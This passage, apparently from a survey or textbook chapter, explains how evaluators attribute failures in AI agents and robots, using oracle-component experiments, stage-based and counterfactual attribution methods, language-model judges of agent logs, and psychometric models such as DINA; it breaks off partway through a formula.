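Repairing the captioner's components one at a time yields gains that add up to 27.5 points, and repairing them together yields 29.1, so on average the repairs hardly interact. This is surprising because the components affect one another so strongly on single photographs. Perhaps the photographs where two repairs helped each other offset those where they overlapped or interfered.

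Measuring interactions takes more runs than measuring separate gains. Two components require four conditions, three require eight, and *n* require 2ⁿ. Interaction estimates are also less precise. If the experimenter uses a different set of 100 tasks in each of the four conditions above, the 95% interval is about 20 ± 12 points for the gain from perception and 30 ± 16 for the interaction. Using the same 100 tasks in every condition usually narrows both intervals.

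### Perfect execution in SCOPER-bench

*SCOPER* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses an oracle, or perfect component, to carry out actions throughout its benchmark. SCOPER-bench has 870 household tasks in two simulators. The model under test chooses skills such as walking to the fridge, opening it or picking something up. A rule-based program, the executor, carries them out in the same way for every agent, so no agent can fail because of poor arm control.

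A perfect executor could also remove a large part of the difficulty, because a real robot has to notice when a grasp has slipped. Wei and colleagues keep this part in two ways. First, after each call, the agent gets images and a message saying only that the call has finished, even if the executor rejected it, so the agent has to judge for itself whether the action worked, as in VIGIL. Second, 180 of the tasks include a deliberate failure. The executor may drop an object or stop short of its target, or a dish the agent has cleaned may become dirty again. Each of these tasks has a twin, not counted in the 870, with the same room and instruction but no failure.

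Many instructions also require the agent to find something out. An agent told to turn off any running taps must first look for them, and in some rooms none is running. The agent has a limited number of calls and must decide when to stop. It succeeds only if it has stopped and the room is in the required state.

GPT-6 Astra, the best of ten models, completed 42.1% of the tasks. Gemini-3.8-flash came second with 27.7%, and four models built for robots completed between 2.6% and 8.2%. The tasks are possible, since people given the same images, commands and limits completed 95.4%.

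The executor also gives the agent some help with grounding. In the standard mode, the agent names a type of object, such as "drawer", and if there are several, the executor gives priority to the one the task is about. In a second mode, the agent has to find the object without a search command and point to it in an image. GPT-6 Astra's success fell to 36.6% in this mode, even though it had three times as many calls, so some of the success in the standard mode depends on the executor's help.

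### True object states and true outcomes

Wei and colleagues then gave the agents two kinds of correct information, one at a time: the true states and arrangement of all visible objects, and whether the last action had achieved its intended effect. These are the results for four of the ten models.

| Model | Usual success (%) | Gain from true object states | Gain from true action outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
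| GPT-6 Astra | 42.1 | 2.1 | 6.8 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 21.6 | 2.1 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.5 | 2.6 | 11.5 |
| Molmo2-ER-4B | 2.6 | 3.1 | 12.3 |

Across all ten models, true object states added 2.1 to 3.6 points and true outcomes added 6.8 to 12.4. Every model gained at least three times as much from true outcomes as from true object states.

Wei and colleagues explicitly decline to rank the models' perception above their judgment of outcomes, because the two oracles differ in how much information they contain and how directly it bears on the task. A list of object states is mostly irrelevant to the next step, and it leaves out everything that isn't in view. An outcome report is a single fact that determines whether the agent should go on or try again. It also partly replaces perception, because without it the agent has to work out from the images whether the drawer opened.

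Vision matters even though true object states brought only a small gain. When Wei and colleagues replaced every image with a black one, GPT-6 Astra's success fell from 42.1% to 6.1%. Perfecting a component shows how much an improvement would add, which can be little even when removing the component shows that the agent depends heavily on it.

Agents still got stuck when they received accurate reports of whether each call had worked. They made the same call at least three times in a row in 22–26% of failed episodes, compared with about a third without the reports, so not knowing the outcome wasn't the only cause of the repetition.

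The twins allow a similar comparison for failures. GPT-6 Astra completed 72.8% of the twins and 59.6% of the same tasks with failures switched on, the largest drop of any model. Molmo2-ER-4B dropped by only about 2 points, from 11.7% to 9.4%, because it had few successes to lose. In the episodes where a failure actually occurred, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 70.8% of the time and Molmo2-ER-4B 16.4%, so the smaller drop doesn't mean that Molmo2-ER-4B is better at recovering.

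### Repairs aimed at the diagnosed faults

A diagnosis is more convincing if a repair based on it works. In SCOPER-bench, every failed episode ended in one of two ways. The agent stopped too early (30–55% of failures, depending on the model) or ran out of calls. Wei and colleagues built a scaffold with three parts to address this:

- A memory lists what the task requires and keeps each item open until the agent has seen evidence that settles it.
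- A check compares the images from before and after each action and decides whether the action worked.
- A controller limits how often the agent can search the same place or retry the same action.

The scaffold's memory and check both use the agent's own model, with no access to the simulator's true states. With the scaffold, Qwen3.8-27B's success rate rose from 18.5% to 37.3%. Three other open models gained between 19.1 and 22.5 points, and GPT-6 Astra gained 4.8. GPT-6 Astra's smaller gain makes sense, because it already stopped early less often than the other models and recovered from most failures.

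Wei and colleagues also tested the parts in a 2 × 2 design with Qwen3.8-27B, treating the memory and the check as one.

| | Without controller | With controller |
|---|---|---|
| Without memory and check | 18.5% | 22.4% |
| With memory and check | 23.9% | 37.3% |

The controller alone adds 3.9 points, the memory and check without the controller add 5.4, and all three together add 18.8. The interaction is 9.5 points, with a 95% interval from 6.9 to 12.0. Unlike the interaction in the worked example, this one remains when the effects are measured as ratios. If the two gains multiplied, the full scaffold would reach about 29%, but it reaches 37.3%.

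The way the episodes end shows why: the memory and check make the agent cautious. With them but no controller, it stops too early much less often, but in 56.1% of episodes it keeps looking and checking until it runs out of calls. Adding the controller lowers that to 35.9%, and the controller itself ends another 6.5% of episodes. A developer who tested the memory and check without the controller would have seen a gain of 5 points and might have given up on a good idea.

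These results are strong evidence that stopping early, misjudging outcomes and getting stuck limit success. They also suggest that the original scaffold was partly at fault. The same Qwen model judges the outcomes with both scaffolds, but the new one makes it compare two images after every action. Some of its earlier misjudgements may have happened because it didn't check the images carefully, even though it was able to perceive the outcomes.

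Wei and colleagues tuned the scaffold on separate tasks, but those tasks came from the same templates as the test tasks, which may have made the gains larger. They also tested the agent on predicting the next command in recordings of a real robot, where the scaffold raised accuracy from 48.0% to 58.4%. Nobody carried out the predicted commands, so this doesn't show that the scaffold would help a real robot complete more tasks.

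### Partly perfect perception

Developers can seldom build a perfect component, and Nushi and colleagues suggest testing imperfect repairs too. In the worked example, raising perception from 50% to 70% would add only 8 points, while perfect perception would add 20. In *PRISM*, Lim, Sun and colleagues (2026) instead started with perfect perception and made it worse.

PRISM has 300 tasks in simulated apartments, at three levels. The first level has explicit instructions, the second has vague remarks such as "I'm tired", and the third requires the agent to deal with at least three objects. In the main experiments, the simulator gives the agent an accurate list of the objects in view. All seven models completed more than 66% of the explicit tasks, so Lim and colleagues conclude that grounding is not the main source of failure "under oracle perception". Because the agent didn't have to identify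 the objects itself, the result can't show whether perception would limit an agent that had to use a camera.

A smaller experiment addresses that question. Lim and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 on 45 tasks with four versions of the list.

| List of visible objects | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete | 74 |
| 20% of objects missing at random | 72 |
| 40% of objects missing at random | 64 |
| Object types named by a vision model | 62 |

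Two points is about one task, so the last two rows are practically equal. The fall from 74% to 62% is five or six tasks. A complete camera-based system might do worse still, because in the last condition the vision model only had to name the types of object in view, and the simulator identified the particular objects.

Lim and colleagues think the vision model did so badly because its errors were systematic. If random noise drops a fridge from the list, the agent can often recover by moving closer. But the vision model tended to miss the objects a task required, such as the fridge. Random noise may therefore be a poor substitute for a real vision system, even if it produces about the right number of errors.

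Poor perception also affected the agent's planning. GPT-5.2 took more steps with the vision model than with the true list, and used about 212,000 tokens per task instead of 113,000. Lim and colleagues attribute this to the planner reasoning longer and in a more exploratory way because it lacked the right objects. Someone who read only the transcripts could easily have blamed the planning rather than the perception.

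### Perfect plans and perfect execution

*PAIR* (Pyo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested oracles separately and together. In its simulated smart home, a robot can operate an appliance by pressing its buttons or by sending it a command through software (an API). One model, the planner, chooses the next subtask, such as picking up a plate, and a second model moves the robot.

The two movement models that Pyo and colleagues tested completed none of the 120 test episodes, with or without a planner or API access. An end-to-end score of zero in every condition doesn't help identify the cause, so the researchers also measured progress, the percentage of required subtasks the robot finished before the first one it missed. They then replaced the planner, the movement model or both in 40 episodes. These are the results for the movement model π0.5 and the planner Qwen3-VL-8B.

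| What moves the robot | Progress with own planner (%) | Progress with perfect plan (%) |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, without API | 6.6 | 6.3 |
| π0.5, with API | 9.2 | 24.2 |
| Perfect execution | 34.1 | 100.0 |

In the first row, perfect plans make no difference because the robot fails to walk to things and pick them up so often that it hardly ever gets far enough for a bad plan to matter. But the planner isn't good enough either. In the last row, where every physical action succeeds, it still completes only about a third of the work. GPT-6 Luna, the best of the five planners tested, reached 57.3%.

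With API access, perfect plans add 15 points and perfect execution adds about 25, while both together add about 91. Around 50 points, more than half of the joint gain, therefore appear only when both are perfect. Some of this interaction comes from how progress is measured, because one early mistake cancels the credit for everything after it. The joint result of 100% shows that all 40 episodes can be completed, so broken tasks can't explain the failures.

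Early failures also hid the value of the API. When Pyo and colleagues started the robot right before a subtask, API access raised π0.5's success at operating appliances from 11.5% to 35.9%. In whole episodes, success rose from 0.4% to only 14.1%, because the robot often failed before it could use the API.

### When a perfect component changes nothing

Alzahrani (2026), in *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, turns this problem into a rule for interpreting such experiments. If replacing a component with a perfect one improves the result, the original component was a bottleneck. If it doesn't, the original may still be faulty, because a later component may fail to use the better input. Alzahrani therefore records such a result as "unresolved", not as evidence that the original component is fine.

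The rule comes from an audit of an agent that invests money in a simulated market. The agent contains no language model, so the numbers are not evidence about language models, but the logic applies to any chain of components. A detector estimates whether the market is rising, stagnant or in crisis. A generator uses the estimate to produce possible future returns, and an allocator uses these to choose investments. The measure of success is the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by how much returns vary.

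The detector often missed crises. But when Alzahrani gave the generator the true market state, the Sharpe ratio rose by only 0.041, with a 95% interval of ± 0.153. Replacing the generator's output with clean historical data for the true market state raised the ratio from 0.465 to 1.141.

The generator's output explains both results. Even when it received the true market state, the gap between its average returns in rising markets and in crises was only 29% of the real gap. A perfect detector could not help much while the generator was discarding most of the detector's information. The detector might matter a great deal once the generator works, but testing this would require replacing the two components separately and together, and Alzahrani didn't run that experiment.

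An easier way to look for masking is to change a component's input on purpose and see whether its output responds. When Alzahrani switched the allocator's input from rising-market returns to crisis returns, its investments changed slightly more than the ideal policy's did, and in roughly the same direction. It was evidently using its input, which is good evidence that the loss occurred before the allocator. An experimenter could test a robot's planner the same way by adding a fictitious obstacle to its list of objects. If the plan never changes, a perfect list won't improve it either.

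The value of correct information also depends on what the agent can do with it. Alzahrani compared policies that knew the true market state with the best fixed mix of two standard portfolios. A policy that could only switch between the two portfolios gained 0.07 ± 0.08, which may not be a real gain. A policy that could choose different investments for each market state gained 0.28 ± 0.08 from the same knowledge. Likewise, telling a household robot that a tap is running won't help if it has no command for turning taps off, and the missing command would make its perception look unimportant.

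When several parts are repaired together, it can also be hard to tell whether the repairs interact. Alzahrani split the generator's output into three parts and tested all eight combinations of repairs. Repairing the average returns alone added 0.020 to the Sharpe ratio, and repairing the set of possible outcomes alone added 0.079, but repairing both added 0.221. The separate gains sum to only 0.099, so more than half of the joint gain seems to come from the interaction. The joint repair clearly helped, but with only six simulated markets, the interval for the interaction includes zero, so the apparent interaction could be chance.

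### What else an oracle changes

Replacing a component with an oracle rarely changes accuracy alone. When something else changes too, the gain doesn't show how much the original component's mistakes hurt performance, though people usually read it that way.

Replacing a component with a perfect one often changes the format of the information as well. GPT-6 Astra's success fell from 42.1% to 14.1% when Wei and colleagues replaced the images in SCOPER-bench with captions that the model itself had written without seeing the task instruction. Its visual ability was the same in both cases, but the captions lacked details needed for the task. An oracle that turns a cluttered picture into a short list can have the opposite effect, because the gain then includes the benefit of the list format.

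To separate the effect of accuracy from that of format, an experimenter can add a third condition in which the agent gets its own, imperfect answers in the oracle's format. The difference between this condition and the oracle is due to accuracy, and the rest of the oracle's gain is due to format. PRISM's comparison comes close to this, because the planner gets a list of objects whether the simulator or a vision model recognises them. SCOPER-bench adds true object states to the usual images without such a control, so part of its small gain of 2.1 to 3.6 points may come from format.

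Oracles can also do part of the task, as Jahin and Parvez's marks on screenshots and NativeEmbodied's aiming command did. PAIR's perfect execution removes the difficulty of every grasp and door. An oracle may also save steps, because an agent that knows its last action worked doesn't need a call to check and can use that call later in the task. If the agent often runs out of steps without the oracle, the experimenter should repeat both conditions with a higher step limit to see how much of the gain remains.

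For these reasons, developers often treat the gain from an oracle as an upper limit on what a better component could achieve, but the true limit can be higher. The other components were built to work with the old one and its faults, and the experiment leaves them unchanged. If the detector were perfect, the captioner's developers could retrain the language model on accurate lists, including lists from pictures of teddy bears in glasses. The captioner might then improve by more than the 10.2 points that workers achieved by correcting the detector alone.

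## How is a single failed run assigned to a stage?

Average gains from oracles describe an agent's failures over many tasks, but a developer often has a single failed run to explain. Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a tray. It judges the cup to be 20 centimetres to the left of its true position, moves its arm there, closes its gripper on air and keeps trying until time runs out. Most people would call this a perceptual fault, but a formal method may classify it differently, depending on its rule. Some methods assign the failure to the first stage that the robot never reached, and others to the earliest error whose correction would have saved the run. Alternatively, a person or a language model can read the record and decide.

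### The first stage that never happened

Ta and Le (2026), in *PACE-Bench*, check simulated robot-arm runs against a fixed order of stages: approach, contact, grasp, stable hold, release and placement. The simulator has a record of where everything is, so a program can test each stage directly. Approach counts once the gripper stays near the object, and contact once it touches the object steadily. A grasp has to follow within 40 time steps of contact. The label for failed run *i* is

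*F*(*i*) = the first stage in the order that the task requires but the program did not observe

The order is that of the list, not of the clock, and the program skips stages that a task doesn't need.

In the cup run, the arm never comes near the cup, so the label is "approach". If the robot had misjudged the position by only three centimetres, the gripper would probably count as near, and the label would be "contact". If the gripper had also pressed against the cup without closing around it, the label would be "grasp". The same perceptual fault can therefore lead to three labels, none of which refers to perception. Ta and Le acknowledge this limit and call their attribution "behavioral rather than causal".

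Three models attempted the same 380 episodes from the same starting positions. π0.5 completed 97.4%, UniVLA 90.8% and OpenVLA 71.1%. The table shows how many of each model's failures received each label.

| First missing stage | π0.5 | UniVLA | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | 0 | 1 | 19 |
| Contact | 0 | 3 | 13 |
| Grasp | 3 | 7 | 24 |
| Stable hold | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Release | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Placement | 5 | 14 | 33 |
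| Unclassifiable | 2 | 9 | 16 |
| All failures | 10 | 35 | 110 |

Of OpenVLA's failures, 29% happened before steady contact, compared with 11% of UniVLA's and none of π0.5's. OpenVLA was also the worst of the three at placing objects. Once it had grasped an object, the object ended up in the right place 88.9% of the time, compared with 94.6% for UniVLA and 98.5% for π0.5. Placement still accounts for only 30% of OpenVLA's failures, compared with half of π0.5's, because OpenVLA's early failures make its placement problems a smaller share of the total. The runs that failed early also ended before they could show what OpenVLA would have done later.

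Because the episodes match, Ta and Le can also ask which failures make up the gap between two models:

share of the gap for stage *k* = (*W*ₖ − *L*ₖ) ÷ (*W* − *L*)

Here *W* is the number of episodes that only the better model completed, and *L* is the number that only the weaker one completed. *W*ₖ and *L*ₖ count the episodes in each group where the failing model's label was *k*. UniVLA completed 97 episodes that OpenVLA failed, and failed 22 that OpenVLA completed, a net difference of 75. Failures up to and including the grasp make up 60% of this difference, with a 95% interval from 46% to 76%. The gap between π0.5 and UniVLA is only 25 episodes, and nearly a third of it is unclassifiable, so it can't show which part of the task separates them.

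*WebSuite* (Li and Waldo, 2024) tests web agents in a small online shop that logs every click and typed word, and compares each agent's log with the correct actions for that point in the task. An agent called SeeAct did well at clicking links in isolated tests, but in whole shopping tasks it reached the search results 13 times and never opened the right product. The log showed where SeeAct failed, but Li and Waldo had to watch the agent to find out that it was clicking the box around the link instead of the link itself.

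They also had to adjust some labels by hand. If an agent abandoned a form after one field, the log listed a series of typing failures, although the agent could type. "Failed to fill in the form" was a better description, but a program that only checks for missing actions can't distinguish between the two.

Writing such checks for every task takes a lot of work. *MANGO* (Valle, Ali and colleagues, 2026) uses AI models to generate them from the instructions. For "store the bottle of water in the fridge", the steps are opening the fridge, picking up the bottle, placing it inside and closing the door, each with a condition the simulator can test. Valle and colleagues watched videos of 336 failed runs and found that the generated checks had identified the first failed step in 78% of them, including all 96 runs from one benchmark and 70% of the 240 from another that uses a humanoid robot.

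The figure was only 50% before they corrected two simulator functions. One of these measured an object's height from the floor, so something resting on a table could count as lifted. A robot that only touched the cup would then pass the check for picking it up, and the failure would be recorded at the next step, placing it on the tray. An evaluator should therefore check some labels against video even if the list of steps is right.

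### The earliest error whose correction saves the run

To get from "approach" back to perception, an evaluator has to look inside the agent. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, do this with CanTest, a method for agents that follow written directions through simulated homes. It compares four of the agent's outputs with references:

- For perception, it compares the names and positions of the objects the agent detects with those from an image-labelling model.
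- For memory, a language model compares what the agent remembers with the reference labels for everything along its route so far.
- For planning, it compares the agent's planned route with one from an expert program that has the full map.
- For decision, it compares the agent's action with the one that its own previous plan called for.

The references for perception, memory and planning stand in for the truth, while the reference for decision is the agent's own plan. In the cup run, the misjudged position fails the perception check. The same error may also fail the memory check, because the agent stores the wrong position, and the planning check, because the route leads to the wrong place. The planner may still have planned correctly from the position it received. The decision check still passes, because the arm goes where the plan sends it.

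CanTest therefore tests which errors mattered. For each one, it keeps the earlier steps as they were, replaces the wrong output with the reference and lets the agent continue. If the run now succeeds, the error counts as failure-inducing. The failure goes to the capability behind the earliest such error:

(*C*\*, *t*\*) = the failure-inducing error (*C*, *t*) with the smallest *t*

where *C* is a capability and *t* a time step. With the true position of the cup, the arm reaches it and the run succeeds, so the label is "perception". But a correct route to the cup would also save the run, and the robot may have misjudged the position and planned the route in the same time step. The formula doesn't break this tie. It seems sensible to choose perception because the planner depends on it, but that is a convention and the replay doesn't establish it.

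Chen and colleagues tested the references by using them to repair the failures that CanTest had found in three navigation agents. Correct outputs repaired 84–86% of the failures attributed to perception, 81–84% for memory, 86–90% for planning and 95–97% for decision. This is good evidence that the references are usable, because the expert's routes could not have repaired so many runs if they often led to the wrong room.

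The same figures are much weaker evidence that the attributions are right. CanTest attributes a failure to a capability only if replacing that capability's output has already made the run succeed. The repair test then makes the same kind of replacement with the same reference, so a high success rate is almost guaranteed. Even so, between 3% and 19% of the runs failed again, possibly because of chance differences between replays.

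Chance can also produce false attributions. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task half the time. A replay from near the start of a failed run then has about a 50% chance of success, even if the correction is irrelevant. If the agent made three irrelevant errors and the evaluator corrects each one in a separate replay, the chance that at least one appears decisive is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. The evaluator could estimate the size of this problem by replaying the failed run several times without a correction.

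Two further experiments would test the attributions. An evaluator could give the agent correct plans in the runs attributed to perception. If that rescued just as many runs, the label "perception" would add little. The evaluator could also introduce a known fault, such as shifting every reported position by 20 centimetres, and count how often the method finds it. Chen and colleagues had people sort 100 of one agent's failures into eight finer types, but they did this to show how varied the failures were, not to check the labels.

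CanTest's totals don't show which capability is weakest either. It found about 72 perception failures and 53 planning failures for the agent ApexNav. But CanTest writes its own test instructions, and its search gives extra weight to capabilities with few failures so far. This weighting helps it find faults of every kind, but makes the totals more equal than they would be in ordinary use.

### A verdict from the record

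Many agents have no separable parts to correct, and many tasks can't be replayed. In those cases, someone has to read the record of the run. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models do this in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Their dataset, Who&When, has 184 annotated failures from 127 systems in which several agents work together, such as one that browses the web, one that reads files and one that directs the others. For each failure, human experts named the responsible agent and the step where it made the decisive mistake. An agent corresponds only loosely to a stage, because a web-browsing agent can fail at perception by misreading a page or at interaction by clicking the wrong thing.

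Zhang and colleagues define a decisive error almost as CanTest does. Correcting it turns failure into success, and if there are several such errors, the earliest counts. But in their definition the later actions are also "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness", whereas CanTest lets the agent continue by itself. Taken literally, this makes the first mistake in any run decisive, because every action after it is corrected too. The annotators, who worked from the logs, did not apply the definition so literally. When several agents had made mistakes, they chose the most severe mistake, which may not be the earliest.

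In 2025, GPT-4o named the agent responsible for the failure 53.5% of the time when it read the whole log at once. It found the right step most often when it read the log one step at a time, but still only 14.2% of the time, barely better than the 11.6% from guessing. On the longer logs, even the best method came within five steps of the right one in only 43% of cases.

Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on Who&When in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. Who&When's short runs average 9 steps and its long runs average 29.

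| Model | Right agent, short runs (%) | Right step, short runs (%) | Right agent, long runs (%) | Right step, long runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9 | 50.8 | 57.1 | 25.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1 | 42.9 | 67.9 | 28.6 |

GPT-4o identified the step with at best about 26% accuracy on short runs and 9% on long ones, so accuracy has since at least doubled on short runs and quadrupled on long ones. But the best model still misses the step in nearly half of the short runs and about 60% of the long ones. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 63 short and 28 long runs, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

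Zheng and colleagues also argue that small models hold more information about the mistaken step than they give in their answers. They trained a simple classifier to find that step from a model's internal activity. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the classifier was right on 47.6% of short runs, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. The classifier had an advantage because it was trained on labelled examples, from which it could learn where in a run annotators tend to place the mistake. It reached 36.5% even with a model of half a billion parameters, which makes this shortcut plausible. Training a classifier on only each step's position and the agent's name would show how much accuracy the shortcut can produce.

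*StepFinder* (2026) treats a run as a sequence that changes over time and deliberately uses a step's position as a clue. It does better than prompting on TracerTraj, a newer dataset whose labels come from replayed runs and deliberately planted faults. Two other trained methods do no better there than the best prompts, so training alone doesn't ensure an improvement. Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) report in *ASCon* that StepFinder names the right step in 52.7% of runs on TracerTraj, while their own method names the right step in 63.3% and the right agent in 81.0%. With only a prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Pro names the right step in 32.7% and the right agent in 54.3%. The location of a planted fault is known, but planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones, and these scores are not comparable with those on Who&When.

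A reader also has to choose a category, and the choice depends heavily on how the question is asked. In *AgentAtlas*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) gave eight models 400 short records of agents at work, most of them containing a mistake. When given a list of nine categories, such as "wrong tool" or "misread observation", the models chose the right one 69–95% of the time. Without the list, they described the problem in their own words, and a program matched each description to a category. Accuracy fell by 14 to 40 percentage points, to between 54% and 62% for all eight models.

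Part of this drop may come from the matching rather than from worse diagnosis. Given a list of stages, a reader of the cup run may choose "perception". Without the list, the same reader might write that the arm closed beside the cup, which is true, but a program would probably file it under interaction. Mazaheri and Mazaheri estimate that their matching sent 3–5% of descriptions to the wrong category, though they did not measure this. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote both the records and the correct labels, and no person checked a sample, so high accuracy with the list may partly reflect agreement with that model's habits.

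The experiment also shows how much step accuracy can depend on a counting rule. The models named the exact step in 9–15% of cases, but came within one step in 77–94%. Mazaheri and Mazaheri suspect that the models and the labels follow different conventions, for example if one marks a tool call and the other marks its result.

The stage assigned to the cup run depends mainly on what the record contains. If it lists only where the robot believed the cup was, a reader sees a sensible movement followed by an empty gripper and may well blame the grasp. A camera image or the cup's true position would make the real cause much easier to see.

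### Runs with more than one error

So far the cup run has had only one original mistake. The rules differ even more when a run has more than one, as in these three versions of the cup run.

| What happens | First missing stage | Earliest error whose correction saves the run | Likely verdict of a reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot misjudges the cup's position and never grasps it | Approach | Perception | Perception, or the grasp if the record lacks the true position |
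| It misjudges the position, looks again, grasps the cup and drops it on the way | Stable hold | Perception or the grip, depending on the replay | The drop |
| It misjudges the position and never grasps the cup, and it has also chosen the wrong tray | Approach | None | Either mistake, or both if the form allows two |

In the second version, the robot recovers from its misjudgement, so most people would ignore that error and blame the drop. The first-missing-stage rule gives the same result, because the robot did eventually approach and grasp the cup. Replaying the run with the misjudgement corrected is less predictable, because the robot will pick up the cup at a slightly different time and angle and may happen not to drop it. If it doesn't drop the cup, the misjudgement counts as the earliest decisive error. Taken literally, Zhang and colleagues' definition always selects the misjudgement,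 because it assumes that the robot does everything right after the correction.

A recovery can also be an accident. Valle and colleagues describe runs in which a robot left a bottle outside a cabinet, then closed the door, which pushed the bottle in. The benchmark's own check tested only the final state and recorded a success. The generated checks caught the mistake because they also tested the steps in between. A method that starts from a list of failed runs would never examine such a case.

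The third version has two errors, each enough to make the run fail. If the evaluator corrects only the position, the robot puts the cup on the wrong tray, and if the evaluator corrects only the choice of tray, the robot still grasps nothing. Because neither correction alone saves the run, neither error counts as failure-inducing and CanTest's rule gives no answer. Yet Chen and colleagues formally state that every failure has exactly one responsible capability. The evaluator would have to correct pairs of errors, and a run with ten detected errors has 45 pairs. The first-missing-stage rule assigns the run to "approach" but leaves out the tray error, so a developer who fixed only the approach would be surprised when the robot failed again.

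In the opposite case, which is easier to overlook, two errors cause a failure only in combination. Suppose the robot misjudges the cup's position by two centimetres and also opens its gripper less than it should. Either mistake alone would be harmless, but together they make the gripper miss. Correcting either one would prevent the failure. Under the earliest-error rule, the run counts as a perception failure only because the robot looks before it opens its gripper. A developer could just as well fix the gripper error, which may be much easier.

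People find these choices difficult too. The three experts who labelled Who&When spent about 84 hours on it, or some 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15–30% of their first labels. They discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed, so the final dataset gives one answer for each run and doesn't record their doubts. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a similar benchmark, reports how well its annotators agreed before any discussion. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step. A common threshold is 0.8, or 0.67 for tentative conclusions.

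If experts disagree this often, some of the answers counted as a model's mistakes are probably reasonable readings of the run. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats disagreement between annotators as information and builds a benchmark that preserves several perspectives on the same failure. In a run like the one with the wrong tray, two annotators can name different errors and both be right. Two labels with the evidence for each are then more useful to a developer than one compromise label.

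## Can statistics separate capabilities that every task mixes?

Reading the records of failed runs takes a long time, and careful readers often disagree about the cause. Similarly, a pupil's wrong answer to a word problem doesn't show whether they misread the text or can't do the arithmetic. Researchers in educational testing have worked on this problem for decades, and evaluators can try the resulting statistical models on agents.

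### Skills, slips and guesses

Researchers who study testing use a Q-matrix to record which skills each task requires. This table has a row for each task and a column for each skill, with a 1 where the task requires the skill and a 0 where it doesn't. For cumulative levels like those of Vision2Web, the 1s form a staircase.

| Task | Perception | Interaction | System building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static page | 1 | 0 | 0 |
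| Frontend | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Full-stack site | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Gu and Xu (2017), in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability*, study a popular model that uses such a table. Its name is DINA, short for "deterministic input, noisy output 'and' gate". DINA assumes that an examinee either has a skill or lacks it. An examinee with every required skill passes unless it slips, and an examinee who lacks even one of them passes only by guessing:

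P(pass task *j*) = 1 − *s*ⱼ if the examinee has every skill that task *j* requires, and *g*ⱼ otherwise

Here *s*ⱼ is the task's slip rate and *g*ⱼ is its guess rate. A guess can be any success without the skills, including one that relies on a shortcut, such as an answer left in a supplied file.

Suppose every task has a slip rate of 0.2 and a guess rate of 0.1. An agent tries five tasks at each level and passes four static pages, three frontends and no full-stack sites. Does it have perception alone, or perception and interaction? The two profiles give the same chance of passing a static page (0.8) and a full-stack site (0.1), so only the frontends matter. Each frontend the agent passes multiplies the odds in favour of interaction by 0.8/0.1 = 8, and each one it fails multiplies them by 0.2/0.9 = 2/9:

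8³ × (2/9)² ≈ 25

If the two profiles seemed equally likely beforehand, the odds are now about 25 to 1 that the agent can handle interaction, even though it failed two of the five frontends.

The same calculation cannot distinguish an agent with perception alone from one with perception and system building. Both have a 0.8 chance of success on static pages and a 0.1 chance on everything else. Every result therefore multiplies the odds between them by 1, and even a thousand more tasks at these levels would not change the odds.

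### Adding tasks that need one skill

To separate those two profiles, the evaluator needs tasks that require only system building, such as connecting a finished interface to a database from a written specification. If the agent passes two of three such tasks, the odds that it has the skill rise to 8² × 2/9, or about 14 to 1. A task that requires only interaction might be to repair the menus and links of an existing page from a written list of faults.

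Of the eight possible profiles, cumulative levels distinguish only four groups. Each kind of single-skill task splits some of these groups.

| Tasks in the benchmark | Groups it can distinguish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Three cumulative levels | 4 | Interaction and system building in agents without perception; system building in agents without interaction |
| Plus tasks for interaction alone | 5 | System building in agents that lack perception or interaction |
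| Plus tasks for system building alone | 6 | Interaction in agents without perception |
| Plus both | 8 | Nothing |

More generally, under DINA, a Q-matrix is complete if, for each skill, at least one task requires that skill and no other. An incomplete Q-matrix can't distinguish all the profiles. For example, if no task requires system building alone, an agent with only that skill lacks another required skill on every task that uses it, so its results look just like those of an agent with no skills.

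Completeness is enough if the evaluator already knows the slip and guess rates. Usually the evaluator has to estimate both these rates and how common each profile is from the same results. Gu and Xu prove that this takes two further conditions. Each skill must be required by at least three tasks, and after setting aside one single-skill task for each skill, no two skills may be required by exactly the same remaining tasks.

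A benchmark with only one task of each of the five kinds above fails both conditions. Only two of its tasks require system building, and the two tasks left after setting aside the single-skill tasks (the frontend and the full-stack site) both require perception and interaction. Adding a second task of each single-skill kind satisfies both conditions.

More data can't make up for a poorly designed set of tasks. In one simulation by Gu and Xu, two tasks each required one skill and eight required both, which breaks the last condition. Even with 100,000 examinees, guess rates of 0.199 and 0.201 for the single-skill tasks fitted the results exactly as well as 0.321 and 0.046, so there was no way to tell from the results that both true rates were 0.2.

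*Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of DINA Models* (2023) extends the completeness requirement to tasks with several grades instead of pass or fail, which is how Vision2Web scores the blocks of a page. *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix* (2018) shows that learning the table itself from the results also requires the true table to be complete.

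### When one strength offsets another

DINA's "and" is a strong assumption. An agent with two of three required skills has no better chance than an agent with none. Item response theory, the family of models behind many standardised tests, drops this assumption and treats ability as a matter of degree. In its simplest form, each examinee has one ability θ, each task has a difficulty *b*, and

P(pass) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − *b*))

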